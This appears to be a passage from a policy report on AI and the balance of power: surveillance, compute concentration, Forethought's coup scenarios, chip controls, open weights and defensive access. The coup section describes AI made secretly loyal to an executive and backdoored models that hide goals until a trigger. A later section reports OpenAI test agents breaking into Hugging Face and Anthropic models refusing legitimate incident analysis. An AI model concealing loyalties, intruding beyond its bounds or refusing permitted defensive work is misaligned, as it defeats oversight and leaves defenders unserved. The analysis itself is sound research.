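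AI could also make a government despotic. Police usually look at camera footage after someone reports a crime, but a model could monitor every camera all the time, which would let officials punish every small offence. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and they get away with it because police cannot watch every junction and can use their judgement. In 2022, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that did the same. Perfect enforcement would remove this freedom for people too, and make bad laws much more harmful.

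The narrow corridor describes both dangers well, but it doesn't predict which one a country will face. A government can also be too strong and too weak at once, for example if it watches all its citizens while its courts take three years to settle a tenant's dispute with a landlord. AI may well produce this combination, because a government can automate surveillance without the public's help, whereas a court has to deal with whatever cases people bring.

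### Who owns the computers?

Almost anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a million copies takes data centres. A 2025 study led by Konstantin Pilz covered about 500 AI supercomputers, only part of the world's total. The United States had about 75 per cent of their computing power and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of it, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Other parts of the industry are even more concentrated. For example, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

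*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers how far such concentration could go. It imagines AI far more capable than that of April 2025, surpassing the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. Today, even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and workers can strike. If AI could replace all of them, a leader would no longer need their support.

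Forethought describes several ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. During an arms race, a president might demand military robots that obey him, and the army might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do if his orders were illegal. The head of an AI company could tell its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass the loyalty on until an army bought one. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into military machines and take them over. The people seizing power might not need to control the whole army. In some coups, a few battalions have been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening.

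Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, so secret loyalties are technically possible. The rest of the scenario is mostly conjecture. Armies would first have to hand much more of their work to machines, and then officers, judges and rival companies would have to overlook the plot or fail to stop it. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead. Leading developers have recently matched one another within months, which lowers the risk, but Forethought warns that the leader could pull far ahead once AI can do AI research by itself.

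### Does access for everyone make people equal?

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This assumes AI will need no more computation than a human brain uses, which nobody can know yet.

Suppose a company runs a billion agents and 100 million people run one each. Everyone has equal access to the same model, but the company has ten times as many agents as everybody else combined. It could assign a thousand agents to oppose one person and use only a millionth of its total. That person would win about 0.1 per cent of the time under the contest formula from the economic models of conflict, with *m* equal to one.

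Having more AI agents helps most with work where each agent adds to the total, such as testing weapon designs or reading millions of messages. It matters less when one success is enough. A burglar who finds one unlocked door can get in however many agents the owner has, unless the owner has used them to check the doors. Some kinds of disruption also take few agents, since a single agent can write 50 court filings. Many people could therefore become able to rob their neighbours or overload the courts without coming any closer to ruling the country, while the owners of the largest data centres gained far more power.

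Governments would have more control over those owners in some countries than in others. Hammond notes that in 2023 China drafted rules that required security reviews of chatbots and banned content that "subverts state power". The American government has less control over its companies and depends on them for much of its computing. Hammond imagines it handing over so many tasks that it becomes little more than a collection of contracts. But even the largest company needs electricity, land and courts to enforce its agreements. Its data centres are hard to hide, and a government can arrest its executives.

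### Could disorder lead to more central control?

Hammond argues that fear can make governments stronger, citing the aftermath of 11 September 2001. Nineteen terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people that day, the anthrax letters followed, and in December a man tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a plane. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, and airports introduced much stricter checks. Hammond thinks the United States overreacted, and he cites an estimate that fear of flying led to about 1,600 additional road deaths over the next year because more people drove.

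Even a few people who misuse AI could lead parks, shops and schools to check every visitor, as airports do. Hammond points out that many shared spaces similarly ban peanuts for everybody, although fewer than 2 per cent of Americans are allergic to them.

Emergency powers can be temporary and still last a decade or two longer than the fear that led to them. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, 55 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011 only 40 per cent thought so. But Congress did not end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records until 2015, and most airline passengers had to take off their shoes until 2025.

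A sudden attack that kills many people is more likely to expand government power than a steady loss of money is. Congress has not responded to cybercrime with anything like the Patriot Act. Fraud and break-ins tend instead to drive people towards companies that can protect them. After the PHP flaws of October 2026, for example, a shopkeeper might sensibly give up her own server and leave repairs to a hosting company. No parliament votes on such a change, and it is hard to reverse once small businesses have lost the skills and equipment to manage on their own.

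Disorder does not always lead to central control, because a government needs money, competent staff and some public trust to expand its powers. Bostrom's preventive policing would need a lot of all three. Where the state lacks them, frightened people may turn to armed groups. In 2013, people in the Mexican state of Michoacán formed militias to fight a drug cartel because the police had failed to protect them.

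### What would show which way power is moving?

The table lists observations that would support each direction.

| What to watch | Governments are losing control | Power is concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and public offices | Delays grow and people settle disputes privately | Officials use AI to clear the extra claims |
| Taxes | Governments collect a smaller share of what people owe | Automated audits collect a larger share |
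| AI models | Open models stay within months of the best closed ones | The gap widens, or developers keep their best models to themselves |
| Computing power | People can run many strong agents on cheap machines | A few companies or states own a growing share |
| After a serious attack | Communities organise their own defence | Emergency surveillance continues after the fear has passed |

Open models remain only months behind closed ones, which favours decentralisation, but companies' share of computing power has grown. If both trends continue, the largest AI companies will probably gain the most power. Governments that can regulate those companies and use AI themselves may also become stronger, while poorly run governments may fall behind the companies and their own citizens.

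## Should dangerous capabilities be kept scarce, or defences spread to everyone?

Governments and AI companies can try to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers, use the time before those capabilities become widely available to prepare for them, or spread defensive tools as widely as possible. Most writers want some of each. They disagree mainly about how long limits on access can last and whether defenders can keep up without them.

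### Keeping capabilities scarce

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for limiting access. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They point out that rival great powers have long cooperated to keep the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and they want these powers to do the same with AI.

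One proposal would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip could also estimate its position, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, from the time signals take to travel to several known points. It would shut down if it left the permitted country.

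They also want AI companies to protect model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. They think keeping out the best state spies would take years of effort and mean losing many foreign researchers. If a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, they think publishing its weights may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to start an epidemic. They suggest an international agreement against publishing any model as capable as an expert virologist. For closed models, they propose filters, identity checks for scientists who need sensitive answers, compulsory government tests of the safeguards, and liability for developers whose models help cause serious harm.

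The plan assumes that dangerous capabilities need many chips. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train models and their test scores. But training costs fall quickly, so regulators trying to contain a given capability would have to watch ever smaller buyers. Running a published model takes far fewer chips than training one. GLM-5.2 would fit on about ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which a criminal could rent.

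In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that chip controls could limit who builds the next leading model, since that always takes an enormous computing cluster. But she argues that helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and the hardware needed to reach it shrinks every year. If a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, she writes, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

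Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that their chip controls would reduce the number of working chips that reach smugglers, not stop smuggling entirely. Toner's objection is also weaker against their virology proposal than against the others. If it takes years to prepare vaccines and clean the air in public buildings, a limit that held for even two years before failing could save many lives. The argument is weaker for hacking, because people can already download models that do much of the work.

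### Using the delay to prepare

Toner calls the time between a leading model and a widely available equivalent an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society can see what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using it to train the operators of essential services, build the newest models into defensive software and plan how to recover from large attacks. Against disease, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work on many viruses. She offers these as examples and says experts should draw up the real list.

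Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, which Toner supports as long as nobody expects the delay to last forever. They can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a new model helps novices, so that preparation starts sooner.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort possible preparations by when they take effect. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to employees of an arms manufacturer. The company could hide its employees' contact details to make the attack harder to attempt (avoidance). It could train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open secret files (defence). It could also keep false documents on its servers, which would make the stolen ones less useful if the criminal got in anyway (remedy).

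They describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, and measuring whether it worked. The measurements feed into the next assessment. They call a society "resilient" if it is good at repeating this cycle.

Defences may not spread quickly enough. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, while open models now trail closed ones by months. Toner accepts that this buffer may be too short. She also worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Booz Allen's test, in which attack software raised a weak model to the level of the strongest, suggests this concern is realistic.

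Many preparations can be made without knowing which capability will spread next. A hospital with tested backups, for example, can recover from an attack whether a person or an AI agent planned it. Such measures can start before any buffer begins, but somebody has to pay for them while the danger still seems remote.

### Spreading defensive technology

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants to speed up protective technologies more than those that help attackers, without giving a central authority more power. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. In Hirshleifer's model, very decisive fighting likewise tends to leave one ruler.

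Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices detect the new virus after a software update. Sixty per cent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. That is enough to end the outbreak of a virus that might have been five times worse than Covid without these defences.

Tools that anyone may copy earn little money, so Buterin also proposes new ways to fund them. In one proposal, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two programs contributed more to a third, and AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of other projects. This could direct money to obscure but essential software, such as XZ Utils.

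The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect extremely capable AI within a few years. They argued that building defences could take decades, so governments must also slow down the dangerous technology. The milder of the two measures he proposed in reply is legal liability for people who use AI to cause harm and for the companies that supply it. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. But the threat of liability would not make a small hospital safer if it cannot afford better security.

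If liability proved too weak, Buterin would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would authorise every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. This would allow more time to build defences, but it would give three organisations the power to stop most of the world's AI. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

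### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

The argument became a commercial and political dispute in July 2026. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, and some American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter began with 25 signatories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. It passed 70 within days and had more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

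The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that many independent researchers can find and fix a model's weaknesses, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the companies would benefit from what they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run models.

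Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models. On 27 July Amodei replied that the company had never asked for one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation of American models, and testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

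Amodei also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a defence could take years to organise. He wants tests to determine how dangerous a model is before anyone publishes it.

Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing could act as a partial ban on open models. A test protects people only if developers may not publish models that fail it, and that rule could keep the most capable open models off the market even if open weights remained legal as a category. Amodei also acknowledges that testing would have to cover the whole world, including China, to be effective.

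The White House adviser David Sacks objected that a testing agency would create long queues and hold back American companies while Chinese ones ignored the rules. He called the agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, according to Fortune (2026). Exempting weaker models, as Amodei suggests, would shorten the queues but would not solve the problem of foreign developers that refuse to be tested.

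Each side has a point about a different threat. A software fix can reach millions of machines within days, which lets many defenders with good models protect people who have none, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that way. The letter discusses cyber-attacks and hardly mentions disease, where Amodei's doubts are most convincing.

### A defender locked out

An attack that month showed how limits on access can hurt a victim. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models. Hugging Face's AI system detected the intrusion, and the company's staff then had to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded actions.

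When Hugging Face investigated a security incident, it first gave the records to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). The records contained real attack commands and exploits, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

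This case is good evidence that a defender can urgently need a permissive model, and that an open model can be good enough even if it isn't the strongest. It is weaker evidence for publishing every model, because Hugging Face has far more AI expertise and hardware than a typical victim, and a closed model with fewer restrictions might have served it equally well. The attack came from a closed developer's models, so a ban on open weights would have hindered Hugging Face without stopping the attacker.

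Sacks cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That reasoning applies to analysing an attack, where the limits stopped only the defender, but it would not justify removing limits on a capability that no open model yet has.

### How approved access works

Tiered access is meant to give defenders capable models without releasing them to everyone. OpenAI began checking the identities of security professionals in February 2026 and launched its wider Daybreak programme in May. By August the programme had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards, for tasks such as finding flaws and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red offers specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for riskier work such as writing exploits (Morris, *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New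 Access to Frontier AI*).

Most small organisations have nobody who could use such a model well, so OpenAI also works through security companies. A town council might hire an approved company to test agreed systems with the model, check the results and help with repairs. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that the approved company keeps control of the model and does not give its customer access. Depending on the work, OpenAI may require identity checks, activity logs and human supervision.

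In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, charities and open-source projects, according to Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. These are some of the organisations that private protection tends to miss. But the value of the subsidy depends on how OpenAI prices its product, and a free scan does not cover the cost of installing the repairs.

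Approval has other weaknesses. A victim that applies during an attack may get access too late. A company also decides who counts as a defender. Honest users can make mistakes, as Calif did when it released the video of its PHP exploit. The scheme keeps a capability scarce only while open models lack it, and in the Vals test, an open DeepSeek model was already not far behind the Daybreak version of GPT-6 Sol.

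### Is four to seven months enough?

Suppose a new frontier model can find a serious flaw that earlier models missed, and an open model can do the same *L* months later. Defenders get the frontier model on the first day, as about 50 organisations did under Project Glasswing. They need *f* months to find the flaw and prepare a fix, which leaves *L* − *f* months to install it. If owners take *h* months to repair half of the affected systems, and keep working at the same rate, the share still exposed when the open model arrives is

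2<sup>−(*L* − *f*)/*h*</sup>.

This example assumes that *f* is two months. For the cloud service, *h* is ten days, because in October 2026 Amazon updated many customers' software within about ten days of the PHP fix. Treating that as the time to repair only half of the systems is cautious. For the hospital, *h* is 244 days, because a 2025 report by the security-testing company Cobalt found that healthcare organisations took that long to repair half of the serious flaws its testers had discovered. The unsupported device has no *h*, because its maker no longer produces fixes.

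| System | Time to repair half | Still exposed after a 4-month lag | Still exposed after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 10 days | Under 2% | Almost none |
| Hospital | 244 days | 84% | 65% |
| Unsupported device | Never | 100% | 100% |

Cobalt's hospital figure is rough because it includes some flaws that an organisation must repair itself, which may take longer than installing a supplier's patch. But some medical equipment cannot be updated until its manufacturer has checked the patch, and some English hospitals still had unpatched computers when WannaCry struck.

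Doubling the lag to between 8 and 14 months would leave 59 per cent of the hospital systems exposed at the shorter lag and 35 per cent at the longer one. Halving the hospitals' repair time instead would leave 71 to 42 per cent exposed, and doing both would leave 35 to 13 per cent. A longer lag helps hospitals a good deal, but it does little for the cloud service, which is already safe, and nothing for the unsupported device unless its owner uses the time to replace it.

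The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that attackers must wait for an open model that can find the flaw by itself. Systems such as exploit_agent can work from the published fix, so a hospital that installs fixes slowly may be in danger from the day the fix appears. Until it installs the fix, it needs other protection, such as a filter that blocks the attack or a separate network for its medical machines. These measures also protect old devices that nobody will ever fix.

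### What governments have done

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged open models. A California law in force since January 2026, SB 53, requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, whether or not they publish their weights.

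By July 2026 the administration was divided. Some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and others accused Chinese developers of copying American models, while Sacks defended open weights. The dispute continued into August. A month before the letter, the government had switched off Anthropic's most powerful model, according to The Next Web. It could do this because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. No order could have done the same to GLM-5.2, since thousands of people may hold copies.

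The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious dangers and report incidents. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, but it cannot delete copies people have already downloaded. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not directly restrict what someone abroad does with a Chinese model.

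These laws mostly require developers to examine and disclose risks. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend setting a level of biological skill above which nobody may publish a model, but none of these laws sets one. A training threshold is a poor substitute because it misses small specialised models.

### Which remedy for which threat?

The best remedy depends on how quickly defenders can protect everyone and how much damage one success would do.

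| Threat | How much would limiting AI access help? | What else protects people? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software that updates itself | A short head start is useful | Capable models for many defenders, and fast updates |
| Attacks on hospitals and small organisations | A longer delay helps if they use it | Tested backups, separate networks, paid help with repairs |
| Attacks on unsupported devices | Hardly at all | Filters, disconnection, replacement |
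| Engineered disease | A great deal, while the limits last | Screening of DNA orders, early detection, clean air |
| Armed drones | Little, because guidance software is easy to copy | Control of explosives, local defences, police work |

For ordinary hacking, the case for broad access is stronger than the case for scarcity. Open models already have much of the skill, most victims can recover, and restrictions on access have sometimes stopped defenders. Delaying the wide release of new capabilities by a few months is still worthwhile if the people who maintain important software get them first. Funding would do the most good where repairs are slow, because a hospital with a better tool for finding flaws has more to fix but no more staff to fix it.

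Strict limits make the most sense for AI models that can guide someone through making a dangerous virus. Few people need such a model, and approved scientists could use one under supervision. A government that delays a safe model by mistake can allow it a year later, but it cannot take back a dangerous model after release. Limits would only delay the spread of this capability, though, and clean air and better vaccines take years to roll out, so governments would have to start paying for these defences while the limits still hold.
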